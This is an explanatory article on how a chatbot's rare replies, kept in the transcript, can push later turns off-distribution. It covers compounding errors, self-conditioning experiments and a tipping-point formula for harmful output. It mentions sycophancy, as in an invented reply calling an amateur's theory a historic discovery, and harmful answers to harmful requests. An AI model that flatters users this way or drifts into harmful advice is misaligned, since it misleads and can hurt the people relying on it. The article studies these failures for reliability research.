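# When a language model's own rare replies become unusual inputs in a long conversation

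## How a model's reply becomes part of its next input

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which computes what text is likely to follow a given text, and software that carries messages between the model and the user. The model stores nothing between messages, so to answer the tenth message it processes the whole conversation again, including its nine earlier replies. Because each reply depends partly on chance, the model sometimes gives an odd one, of a kind it produces once in several hundred tries. That reply stays in the transcript and becomes part of the input for later answers. The model may then be processing a conversation unlike those its developers trained and tested it on. Experiments are needed to find out whether this makes its answers worse, and how often.

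### Drawing a reply from probabilities

Language models handle text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is what "sampling" means, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 such draws. If $x$ is the input and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

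$$P(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on every token drawn before it, so the feedback at issue here already operates inside a single reply.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature $T$, the software in effect raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Two candidates at 90% and 10% keep those values at temperature 1, but move to about 99% and 1% at temperature 0.5, and to 75% and 25% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software picks the most probable token, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 60 edited conversations three times each at temperature 0, and only 43 landed in the same class (better, worse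 or unchanged) all three times. Developers can't always adjust the setting. Claude Opus 5, for example, rejects requests with a non-default temperature, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

Some software also discards the least likely tokens at each step. This only partly prevents unlikely replies, because a reply can become unlikely through a series of fairly ordinary choices. For example, two tokens in a row with a 5% chance each give an opening a probability of one in 400.

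### What the next request contains

A model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed during a chat, but the context, all the text the model reads before it answers, grows. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request, because by default the interface stores nothing. In its example, the first message is "Hello, Claude", an input of 12 tokens. The next request contains that message, the reply "Hello!" and a new question, for a total of 30 tokens. OpenAI describes the same arrangement for its own models. Its servers can store the conversation for the developer, but the model still receives the earlier tokens as input, and the developer still pays for them.

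The context usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from whoever runs the chatbot. According to OpenAI's developer reference, these take precedence over the user's instructions. The user's messages and the model's replies then alternate. The model may not have written those replies. OpenAI describes them as "presumed" to have been generated by the model, and Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier replies themselves. Researchers often do this to swap one reply for another and see what changes.

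Old replies can stay in the context for a long time. Claude Opus 5 accepts a million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million characters of English. Unless the software cuts or summarises older text, the model's odd reply to a user's second message will normally still be there when it answers the two-hundredth.

A survey of research on long conversations, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, puts the process into symbols. Write $q_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ for the reply. The history before the reply is $h_t=(q_1,r_1,\dots,q_t)$, and the model draws

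$$r_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad \text{after which} \qquad q_{t+1}\sim P(\,\cdot \mid h_t,r_t).$$

The weights $\theta$ have no subscript $t$ because they are the same at every turn. If the model behaves differently at turn 40 than at turn 1, the difference must come from $h_t$ or from random sampling. In the right-hand formula, a reply enters the next input both directly, word for word in the transcript, and indirectly, through what it prompts the user to write.

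### Post-training and the two kinds of rarity

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, it will continue almost anything in almost any way. Post-training makes it an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations, then adjust it to make the replies that people or automatic graders prefer more probable. This concentrates probability on a much narrower range of replies. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. Across the models studied, post-training cut it by a factor of two to five, and at the very start of a reply it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2.

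The narrowing is in meaning more than in wording. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model with published intermediate training stages. They scored how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning, with 0 for no difference. The average score over 15 tasks was 0.32 before post-training, and 0.12 and 0.11 at the end of two different post-training sequences. Variety of vocabulary and phrasing held steady or rose. On story-writing prompts, one of those sequences raised the score for wording from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered the score for meaning from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was telling much the same story in many different words.

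This is why it makes no sense to judge a reply's rarity by its exact text. Suppose that a model has only 1.2 plausible tokens to choose from at each step, the low end of what Yang and colleagues saw. A 300-token reply is then one of roughly $1.2^{300}\approx 6\times10^{23}$ about equally likely replies. By that standard practically every long reply that any user has ever received was astronomically rare, including all the dull ones. The useful quantity is the total probability of every reply of a certain kind, however worded:

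$$P(K \mid x)=\sum_{y\in K}P(y \mid x)$$

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the elicitation probability of the input $x$, where $K$ is the behaviour of interest. Somebody has to decide which replies count as $K$, and the probability depends on that choice. For example, replies that call the idea a historic discovery are rarer than replies that praise it too much.

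A kind of reply has *sampling rarity* when the model seldom gives it to an ordinary input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single draw can miss. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, 10,000 times each, and had an automatic grader label the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random draws, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the two figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Because the requests were harmful, these rates are weak evidence about everyday questions. The researchers also found that innocent rewording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A kind of reply is therefore rare only relative to a particular input,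 and may be common once the input has changed.

*Input rarity* describes a kind of input that seldom occurs in training, testing or use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, isolated it by running very small models at temperature 0, so that the input determined the output and the only randomness was in which input the model received. They studied outputs that between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion inputs produce. They were concerned that such inputs can become much more common when the mix of inputs shifts.

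Sampling rarity and input rarity are unrelated in a test that sends one message and scores one reply. A conversation connects them, because a rare reply at one turn can make the next input unusual. This doesn't always happen; if a model answers a cooking question in rhyme for once, the conversation will probably carry on as usual. A user can also make the context unusual without the model's help.

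### An invented conversation

This example and its numbers are invented. An amateur physicist writes to a chatbot, "I think gravity is time leaking slowly out of matter. I've pasted in two pages. Any comments?" If the chatbot answered this message from scratch many times, nearly all of its replies would be measured, such as "It's an appealing picture, but there is no equation yet, so there is nothing to check. Can you get the inverse-square law out of it?" About one in several hundred would be more like "This is a historic discovery. You have seen what physicists missed for a century." Whichever reply the user gets, they then write, "Thanks. What should I do next?"

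After the measured reply, the next input consists of the system prompt, the two pages, a request for an equation, and a question about what to do next. Many conversations follow this pattern, in which someone brings a draft, gets criticism and asks for help with it. The obvious continuation here is to start on the inverse-square law.

After the historic-discovery reply, the next input has the same system prompt, the same two pages and the same closing question, but the assistant's turn between the pages and the question is now an announcement that the user has overturned physics. Post-training has made the model unlikely to write such a reply, so it has seldom had to continue a conversation containing one. The conversation is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike those on which the assistant's behaviour was trained and tested. A plan for contacting journals and the press would be consistent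 with the announcement, but a retraction would be more consistent with the training.

The mechanism doesn't determine whether the model will retract the odd reply or go on to write the press release. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls over the course of a text and that inserting unexpected text raises it again, so an odd reply might partly reverse the narrowing that post-training produced. But the branching factor measures only how many next tokens are plausible, and more variety could as easily lead to the retraction as to the press release. Models do sometimes disown a strange history. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced a model's earlier replies with unrelated filler, and in one case GPT-5.2 remarked that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologised. How much one historic-discovery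 reply adds to the risk over a whole conversation depends on how often the model recovers in this way, and has to be calculated. Persona drift is a slower version of the same problem, in which the model gradually moves away from the assistant character that training gave it, even without a single striking reply.

### Three possible causes of trouble

The invented user asks the same follow-up question in both versions, but a real user who has just heard that they made a historic discovery is likely to write back with more excitement, bigger claims and perhaps a question about quitting their job. The conversation may also run longer. If the chatbot is giving terrible advice by turn 30, there are three possible causes. The model's own earlier replies may be influencing it. The user's messages may be the problem, and would have led to the same bad advice even after thirty sensible replies. Or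 the model may handle any very long text less reliably, whatever the text contains. The rest of the text tries to separate these causes because they need different fixes. For example, deleting an old reply wouldn't help if the cause is a user who keeps pushing.

Existing experiments suggest that a model's own replies account for only part of its decline in conversations with several turns. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues gave five models the same tasks in two forms, one with complete instructions in a single message and the other with the instructions spread over several turns. Spreading them out lowered scores by 0.137 to 0.224 points on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. All three causes could contribute to that loss. When the team replayed the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", the average score rose by just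 0.027. On a smaller set of 264 conversations, they also repeated the word to match the length of each original reply. This raised the score by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, so the shorter history does not explain the gain.

The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Blanking out the model's own old replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling functions but lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, presumably because the replies there contained code worth keeping.

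Huang and colleagues blame the earlier replies more strongly. They used an automatic judge to look for "context pollution", meaning errors or habits that carry over from earlier replies into later ones, and it flagged about 14% of 729 turns in conversations based on real chat logs. When they replaced the earlier replies with filler of equal length for the 96 flagged turns in the three most common categories, the errors disappeared in all 96. This is good evidence that length did not cause these particular errors. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the earlier replies do, because an error cannot carry over from a reply that has been removed, and some of the errors would probably have disappeared if the model had generated the turns again with the original replies in place.

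None of this yet concerns *rare* replies. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a technique for plotting complicated data, and three turns later asks for t-SNE, a rival technique, instead. The model carries over a setting from the UMAP code, which causes a bug. When the earlier reply is removed, the model writes the t-SNE code correctly. That earlier reply was ordinary code, so a model's own replies can affect later ones without being unusual. To show that rare replies matter more, an experimenter would have to hold the user's messages and the length fixed and compare two replies that the model itself produced, one typical and one that it gives only once in several hundred tries.

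## Calculating how far one rare reply raises later risk

Suppose someone ran that experiment and found that an odd reply makes the next answer a hundred times more likely to go wrong. Whether this matters in practice would still depend on how often the odd reply comes up. Let $e$ be the probability of an odd reply at one turn, $f_0$ the chance of failure at the next turn after an ordinary reply, and $f_1$ the chance after an odd one. "Failure" is whatever the tester decides to count, such as advising the amateur physicist to quit their job. The total risk at the second turn is

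$$P(\text{failure})=(1-e)\,f_0+e\,f_1 .$$

The odd reply leads to more failures than the ordinary one when $f_1/f_0$ exceeds $(1-e)/e$, which is roughly $1/e$ for small $e$. If the odd reply occurs once in 500 tries, it must make failure about 500 times more likely to account for most failures. A hundredfold increase in the chance of failure after the odd reply would raise the overall risk by only about a fifth.

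Since $f_1$ can't be more than 1, the odd path can dominate only when $f_0$ is smaller than about $e$, so rare replies can't be the main cause of common failures. If a chatbot gets 5% of follow-up questions wrong, replies that it gives once in 500 tries can account for at most 0.2 of those five percentage points. The bug that carried over from the UMAP code is probably a common failure, so the ordinary earlier replies are the place to look for its cause. Rare replies are a plausible main cause only of failures that are even rarer than the replies, but these include many of the failures people worry about most.

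The formula holds whatever causes the failures, so it doesn't show whether the odd reply caused them. If the reply mostly appears when a user has been trying to elicit it, $f_1$ will be high partly because of the user. The quantity $e(f_1-f_0)$ measures the extra risk caused by the reply itself only if $f_1$ and $f_0$ come from an experiment that changes nothing except the reply.

### Fifty turns instead of two

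In a longer conversation, the model can produce an odd reply at any turn, and the effects of that reply can last. If the risk stays high for ten turns instead of one, roughly a tenth of the ratio above is enough for odd replies to account for most of the risk.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In the ordinary state, the chatbot fails with probability 0.0001 per turn. With probability 0.002 per turn it gives an odd reply that puts the conversation into a drifted state, and from the next turn on it fails with probability 0.1 per turn. The conversation counts as failed at the first failure. Writing $a=1-0.0001-0.002=0.9979$ for the chance of getting through one turn in the ordinary state, the chance of failure within 50 turns is

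$$P_{50}=1-a^{50}-0.002\,\frac{a^{50}-0.9^{50}}{a-0.9}\approx 1-0.900-0.018\approx 0.081 .$$

The 0.900 is the probability that the conversation has neither drifted nor failed, and the 0.018 is the probability that it has drifted but not yet failed. So about 8.1% of conversations fail. Without the drifted state, the failure rate would be $1-0.9999^{50}$, or 0.5%. The drifted state multiplies the risk by 16, even though about nine conversations in ten never enter it.

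This assumes the model never recovers. Suppose instead that after each drifted turn without a failure, the conversation has some chance of returning to the ordinary state, for instance because the model retracts what it said.

| Chance of recovery per turn | Average length of a drifted spell | Conversations that fail within 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 turns | 8.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 turns | 3.7% |
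| 0.5 | 1.8 turns | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 turns | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1 turn | 1.5% |

(The average lengths ignore the 50-turn limit.) A modest chance of recovery prevents more than half of the failures. Raising it further helps less, because even a model that always recovers first spends one turn at 10% risk. Predicting failures in long conversations therefore requires knowing the recovery rate about as much as the rate of odd replies, and measuring it requires tests that continue past the first odd reply.

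The model is crude because it assigns the same risk to the twentieth drifted turn as to the second, whereas a user who has spent twenty turns planning a press conference may be harder to dissuade. It also doesn't account for how the conversation entered the drifted state. If users caused all of those entries, at the same rate of 0.002, the failure rate would still be 8.1%, so a good fit to real failure rates wouldn't show that the language model's replies caused the drift.

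Without recovery, doubling the length from 5 turns to 10 raises the risk from 0.23% to 0.79%, a factor of 3.4, while doubling it from 50 to 100 raises the risk from 8.1% to 17.3%, a factor of 2.1. In a short conversation, doubling the length doubles the number of chances to drift and roughly doubles the time left to fail afterwards, so the contribution from drift grows with the square of the length. In a long conversation, most drifted conversations have already failed, so the risk grows closer to proportionally with length.

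### Where the square comes from

The result behind this comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying recordings of an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that a program's own actions determine which situations it meets next. If it learns to steer a racing car from a good driver's laps, it mostly sees the middle of the road, and one bad turn takes it to the edge, where it has no examples to copy. They showed that errors can compound, with a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps.

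Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the exact statement. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let $J(\pi^*)$ be the expert's expected total cost over $T$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the learner $\pi$ departs from the expert *in the situations that the expert gets into*. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon .$$

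Roughly, the learner has $T$ chances to make a mistake, each with probability $\epsilon$, and one mistake can lead to errors on up to $T$ steps. Because $\epsilon$ doesn't measure what the learner does after a mistake, the bound has to assume that every later step is also wrong.

It is only an upper bound, but some problems do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen from 2006, in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the *correct* previous item and then has to run on its own previous predictions. The expected number of mistakes is

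$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12 .$$

This matches a yes-or-no sequence in which one error reverses every later answer until a second error happens to reverse them back. With $\epsilon=0.002$ and $T=50$ it comes to 2.4 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the program received the correct previous item each time. (These are total mistakes. The 8.1% above counts conversations with at least one.)

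The extra loss grows at most in proportion to the length $T$ if two conditions hold. First, the learner has a low error rate, now written $\epsilon$, in the situations that it gets into itself. Second, mistakes are repairable, meaning that if the expert took over right after a wrong action, the later loss would rise by at most some amount $u$. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. If even the expert could not recover, $u$ may be as large as $T$, which makes the bound proportional to $T^2$ again.

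Their training method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), aims to meet the first condition. The program first learns from the expert's recordings. Then it acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. These labelled situations are added to the training data, the program trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, and it outperformed earlier approaches. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to let the model generate whole conversations, leave its odd replies in, and have someone write the best next reply to each, such as a retraction of the historic discovery.

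In text generation, this mismatch is called "exposure bias". During training the model predicts each word from correct earlier words, but in use it predicts from words it generated itself. In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed replacing some of the correct earlier words with the model's own predictions during training, and replacing more of them as training goes on. The model still learns to predict the next word of the original text, even after one of its own mistakes. In DAgger, by contrast, an expert looks at the mistake and chooses what should follow.

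The theory may apply only partly to chatbots. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) counts text generation among the applications of imitation learning, but it also re-examines whether plain copying carries the quadratic penalty usually attributed to it. Chatbots also aren't trained by copying alone. Training on people's preferences typically scores replies that the model generated itself, so the model has had some practice with its own output. The theory fits best where the earlier assistant turns in the training conversations are all well behaved or written by someone else, because then the model has had no training in how to continue after an unusual reply of its own.

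### When a model treats its own inventions as information

The bounds allow things to go wrong after a slip, but they don't explain why a language model in particular would continue in the wrong direction. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a reason in *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. Every text a model sees in pretraining comes from outside the model, and its author may know things the model doesn't. If a document begins with a Princeton physicist's remark that the best simulation method in some obscure field is the "Neural Pseudospectral Method", a reader who has never heard of the field can still infer that the author will keep treating this method as the best, and that it probably is. Models learn to make such inferences because doing so helps them predict what comes next.

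The same habit causes errors when the model generates text. If it names a method it knows nothing about, it has made the method up, but the name then appears in the context just like a fact from a document. In nostalgebraist's view, post-training makes this worse because it teaches the model to write like an ideal expert, who has no reason to stop halfway and say that the previous paragraph was wrong. This would help explain why chatbots are overconfident and reluctant to revise their opinions.

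nostalgebraist doesn't present this as the only cause. Training a model to admit ignorance is also hard because whoever writes the examples has to know what the model knows, as well as what is true. A footnote grants that a model can gain something from its own text, for instance when it reasons step by step or reminds itself of a fact it tends to forget. A commenter added a counterexample from o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. In one of its published reasoning traces it begins a sentence that ought to end in a fact, lacks the fact, backs up and works it out. So training can weaken the habit. nostalgebraist suggests something close to DAgger for this: a second round of training on the "expert's" own output that encourages caution wherever the output was false or varied from one sample to the next.

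The argument supports the claim that a model's own replies matter, but not, by itself, the claim that their rarity matters. An invented citation in an otherwise typical answer would mislead the model as much as a bizarre announcement would, and perhaps more, since it looks more like something an expert would write.

Probability theory offers a way to estimate how much one rare reply raises later risk, though this is an argument and not a finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model in effect assigns odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant in a conversation is a flatterer rather than a careful assistant. A careful assistant would announce a historic discovery once in 500 replies, and a flatterer once in two. The announcement is then 250 times likelier from the flatterer, so after reading it the model should put the odds at 1 to 4. The announcement was in fact a fluke of sampling and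 gives no evidence about which kind of assistant is replying. But a model that learned to predict other people's text would treat it as strong evidence, and the rarer a reply is from a careful assistant compared with a flatterer, the stronger that evidence would be. Experiments would have to show whether trained chatbots behave anything like this.

One objection is that none of this is off-distribution. The model gives some probability to any reply it samples, and the pretraining text surely contains many examples of people telling amateurs that they have overturned physics, and of what happens next. A model that predicted its pretraining text perfectly would also generate text with the same statistics, so there would be no shift in that sense, however odd an individual passage looked.

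The objection is right about pretraining, so "off-distribution" here refers only to post-training and testing. The model may know very well from forums and novels how a conversation continues after a historic discovery is announced, but its developers seldom taught it how they want it to respond at that point. The objection doesn't affect Nostalgebraist's point about invented facts, because generated text can have all the right statistics and still be false.

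This also makes it harder to judge the effect of the narrowing that post-training produces. Making the historic-discovery reply rarer lowers $e$, but it also gives the model less practice at continuing from one, so $f_1$ may go up. If $e$ fell from one in 500 to one in 5,000 while $f_1$ rose from 2% to 20%, the odd path's contribution would be unchanged, but a test that samples only first replies would show a tenfold improvement. This is only an argument, and training on good behaviour might equally well spread to unusual contexts and lower both numbers.

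### A formula for the tipping point

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, think they can use the numbers inside a model to predict when it will fail. They published their work in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Two preprints from earlier that year give the derivation and the tests.

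*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) gives the derivation. A transformer, the kind of network used in current chatbots, turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In a step called attention, it compares the latest piece with the earlier ones by taking dot products, which are large when two vectors point the same way or are long. It then averages all the pieces, giving more weight to those that match best. Johnson and Huo call this average a compass needle and approximate the whole network by one such step. They also compute two reference vectors. $\mathbf B$ is the average of six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and $\mathbf D$ is the average of six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". At low temperature, the next piece of text will be of the kind whose reference vector has the larger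 dot product with the needle.

If the user's question already matches $\mathbf D$ better than $\mathbf B$, the answer is bad from the start. If it matches $\mathbf B$ better, the answer starts well, and each good sentence pulls the needle further towards $\mathbf B$. One would expect that to be safe. But because dot products reward length, $\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf D$ can be larger than $\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf B$, and then every good sentence brings the bad one closer. For a conversation made up of pieces $\mathbf P_1,\mathbf P_2,\dots$, the number of good pieces before the switch is

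$$n^*=\frac{\sum_i(\mathbf P_i\cdot\mathbf B-\mathbf P_i\cdot\mathbf D)\,e^{\mathbf P_i\cdot\mathbf B/T_{\text{eff}}}}{(\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf D-\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf B)\,e^{\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf B/T_{\text{eff}}}},$$

rounded up, where $T_{\text{eff}}$ is a scaling constant of the network. (If the numerator is negative, the switch is immediate.) Johnson and Huo illustrate it with two-number vectors: $\mathbf B=(0.8,0)$, $\mathbf D=(0.9,0.5)$, and a question $(0.4,-0.3)$ that appears twice with two pieces of other material in between. With $T_{\text{eff}}=1$, the formula gives a switch after one good piece if the other material is $(0.2,0.2)$, which leans towards $\mathbf D$, and after four if it is $(-0.2,-0.2)$.

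The finding that got the most attention is that the order of questions matters. According to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), the team asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. The sum in the formula doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so within this approximation order can matter only through the model's own replies. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those replies, since changing the order also changes which questions come before each answer.

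The February tests used six small models and three loaded questions (such as "Is the Earth flat?"), for 18 combinations. The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 16 of them, three more than always guessing "immediate" would have got right. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) added a seventh model with 12 billion weights and reported 19 correct out of 21, or 18 of 19 without two borderline cases. Europa Press gives the second figure for the published paper. Johnson and Huo compare the 19 with a coin flip, which is much easier to beat than always guessing "immediate".

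The definition of the outcome is a bigger problem. After the model has produced one token, the method predicts an immediate switch if the text so far has at least as large a dot product with $\mathbf D$ as with $\mathbf B$. It records an *observed* immediate switch by the same comparison on the same text, so prediction and observation agree more or less automatically in immediate cases. In a separate check that avoids this problem, Claude and a human sorted 704 generated sentences by meaning, and the sorting agreed with the vectors about the presence of bad content in 16 of the 18 combinations. Both disagreements involved sentences like "The Earth is not flat", which the vectors put on the flat-Earth side. But "bad" here included off-topic and degenerate text, and models this small produce a lot of both.

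The seven models (versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) have had no post-training, so they have no assistant behaviour to lose. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that post-training could in principle move $\mathbf B$ and $\mathbf D$ far enough apart that the switch never happens for a given topic, although they expect it to happen again with new topics. They can't compute the vectors for commercial chatbots, so they argue instead that patterns in tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, are compatible with the formula.

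They conclude that random sampling isn't the cause of the switch, because it happens even at temperatures near zero. This result shows only that a switch can happen without a rare reply. They also note that random draws can decide the answer when a question is close to the boundary between $\mathbf B$ and $\mathbf D$, so an unlucky reply could still start a switch.

The May preprint comes closer to real use because it covers 207,443 chatbot replies from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The best predictor of a harmful reply was the share of earlier content that was harmful, with an odds ratio of 4.7. A harmful user message just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length made almost no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.04, which is evidence against the idea that these chatbots went wrong simply because the chats were long. Johnson and Huo also argue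 that the gap between 4.7 and 2.7 rules out a persistent topic as the explanation. This is less convincing because the first odds ratio is for a share and the second is for a yes-or-no variable, so their sizes are hard to compare. A user with a fixed delusion would also fill the earlier conversation with harmful content and draw harmful replies later, whatever the chatbot had said in between.

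## Editing the chat history to see whether old errors cause new ones

Experimenters can edit the chat history to rule out the user and the topic as explanations for new errors. They keep every user message unchanged, replace some of the assistant's earlier replies with others of about the same length, and have the model write the next reply many times for each version. If accuracy differs between the versions, the content of the earlier replies must be the cause. The method works for anything from arithmetic to a single reply in a mental-health chat.

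The measured effect of old mistakes depends on which conversation is used for comparison. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right in a fresh conversation and 60% right after 99 turns full of mistakes (these numbers are invented). The 35-point gap combines the effect of the mistakes with the effect of length. If the same model gets 85% right after 99 turns without mistakes, then length accounts for 10 points of the gap and the mistakes account for the other 25.

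### A running total with planted mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this design on a simple task that requires no planning or factual knowledge. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user sends one word, and the model has to add that word's number to a running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right replies to "alarm" and then "coach" are 88 and 57.

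Most of the models almost always got the first step right, and they were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. If a model's accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, its chance of a perfect run would fall to one half only after $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.99\approx 69$ turns, so the models' accuracy on individual turns was falling as the conversation went on.

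To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with artificial totals in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier total was correct, accuracy was lower than at the first turn. This drop is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further when they raised the share of wrong totals, an effect they call self-conditioning.

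Length alone reduced accuracy much less in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong totals rose, so size did not remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. The most likely continuation of a transcript full of wrong totals is another wrong total, and larger models are better at finding likely continuations. This explanation is close to nostalgebraist's argument that a model uses its own output as information about whoever is writing.

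The histories with many errors are very unusual inputs. A model that gets 99% of turns right makes about one mistake in a 99-turn history, so it would practically never produce one in which half the totals are wrong. For such a model, only the results from histories with very few errors matter in practice. The other results are still good evidence that self-conditioning exists, but they don't show how much it hurts in ordinary use.

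Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable for the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out private working before each answer, even when *every* earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. They also suggest that the models may benefit because the software deletes the working from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh. When the researchers read the working, they found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

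That last detail is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule. Turn accuracy counts an answer as correct if the model adds correctly to the previous total, even when that total is wrong. This is sensible, because otherwise one slip would make all later answers wrong. But a thinking model that ignored the old totals and added up all the numbers from the start would reach the true total, which would count as an error if the previous total was false. Scoring turn 100 against the true total would create the opposite problem. An ordinary model that added correctly to a false total would fail, and some of the apparent self-conditioning would just be an old wrong total carried forward. Anyone repeating the experiment should score it both ways.

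When Sinha and colleagues asked an ordinary model to reason step by step, its accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. This version of the experiment is harder to run. If the earlier turns contain only answers, the models stop writing out their reasoning. If the experimenter changes an answer but leaves the correct reasoning above it, the transcript contradicts itself, and the test measures how the model handles contradictions. The researchers generated flawed reasoning with a program, which also requires deciding whether to put the flaw in the lookup or in the addition.

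They also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work, using failed AI agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). They searched the annotations for repeated mistakes and did not edit any histories. An agent may repeat a mistake simply because the task is too hard for it, so these percentages don't measure how often old errors caused new ones.

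*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026), a follow-up, again tests Qwen3 models of the same sizes. It scores the components of a task separately and compares inserted blocks of text with irrelevant blocks. The second change is useful because inserting almost any text could disturb a model.

### Newer reasoning models and wrong drafts

The result for thinking models does not hold for harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on competition mathematics, science questions, code and puzzles. They put one or two failed solutions to a problem in the context, told the model to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The table gives the average accuracy of five of the models over four sets of mathematics problems.

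| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The two strongest models lost little accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B lost about two thirds of its accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost 16 points, although it belongs to the family that ignored wrong totals in the running-sum task. This could be because a thinking model can add up numbers without looking at its old totals, whereas the instructions here required it to work through the wrong solution before writing its own.

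Cheng and colleagues chose difficult problems. They kept only those on which three fairly strong open models gave at least two correct and two incorrect answers, which left 60 problems in the four mathematics sets. The drop would probably be smaller on easier problems.

Even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, accuracy on most tasks remained well below its level without a draft. Results from the Game of 24 give some idea of why. In this puzzle, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. When the models were given a wrong draft, their new solutions had trees more similar to the draft's than when they started from scratch. They were reusing parts of the draft's approach without copying it outright.

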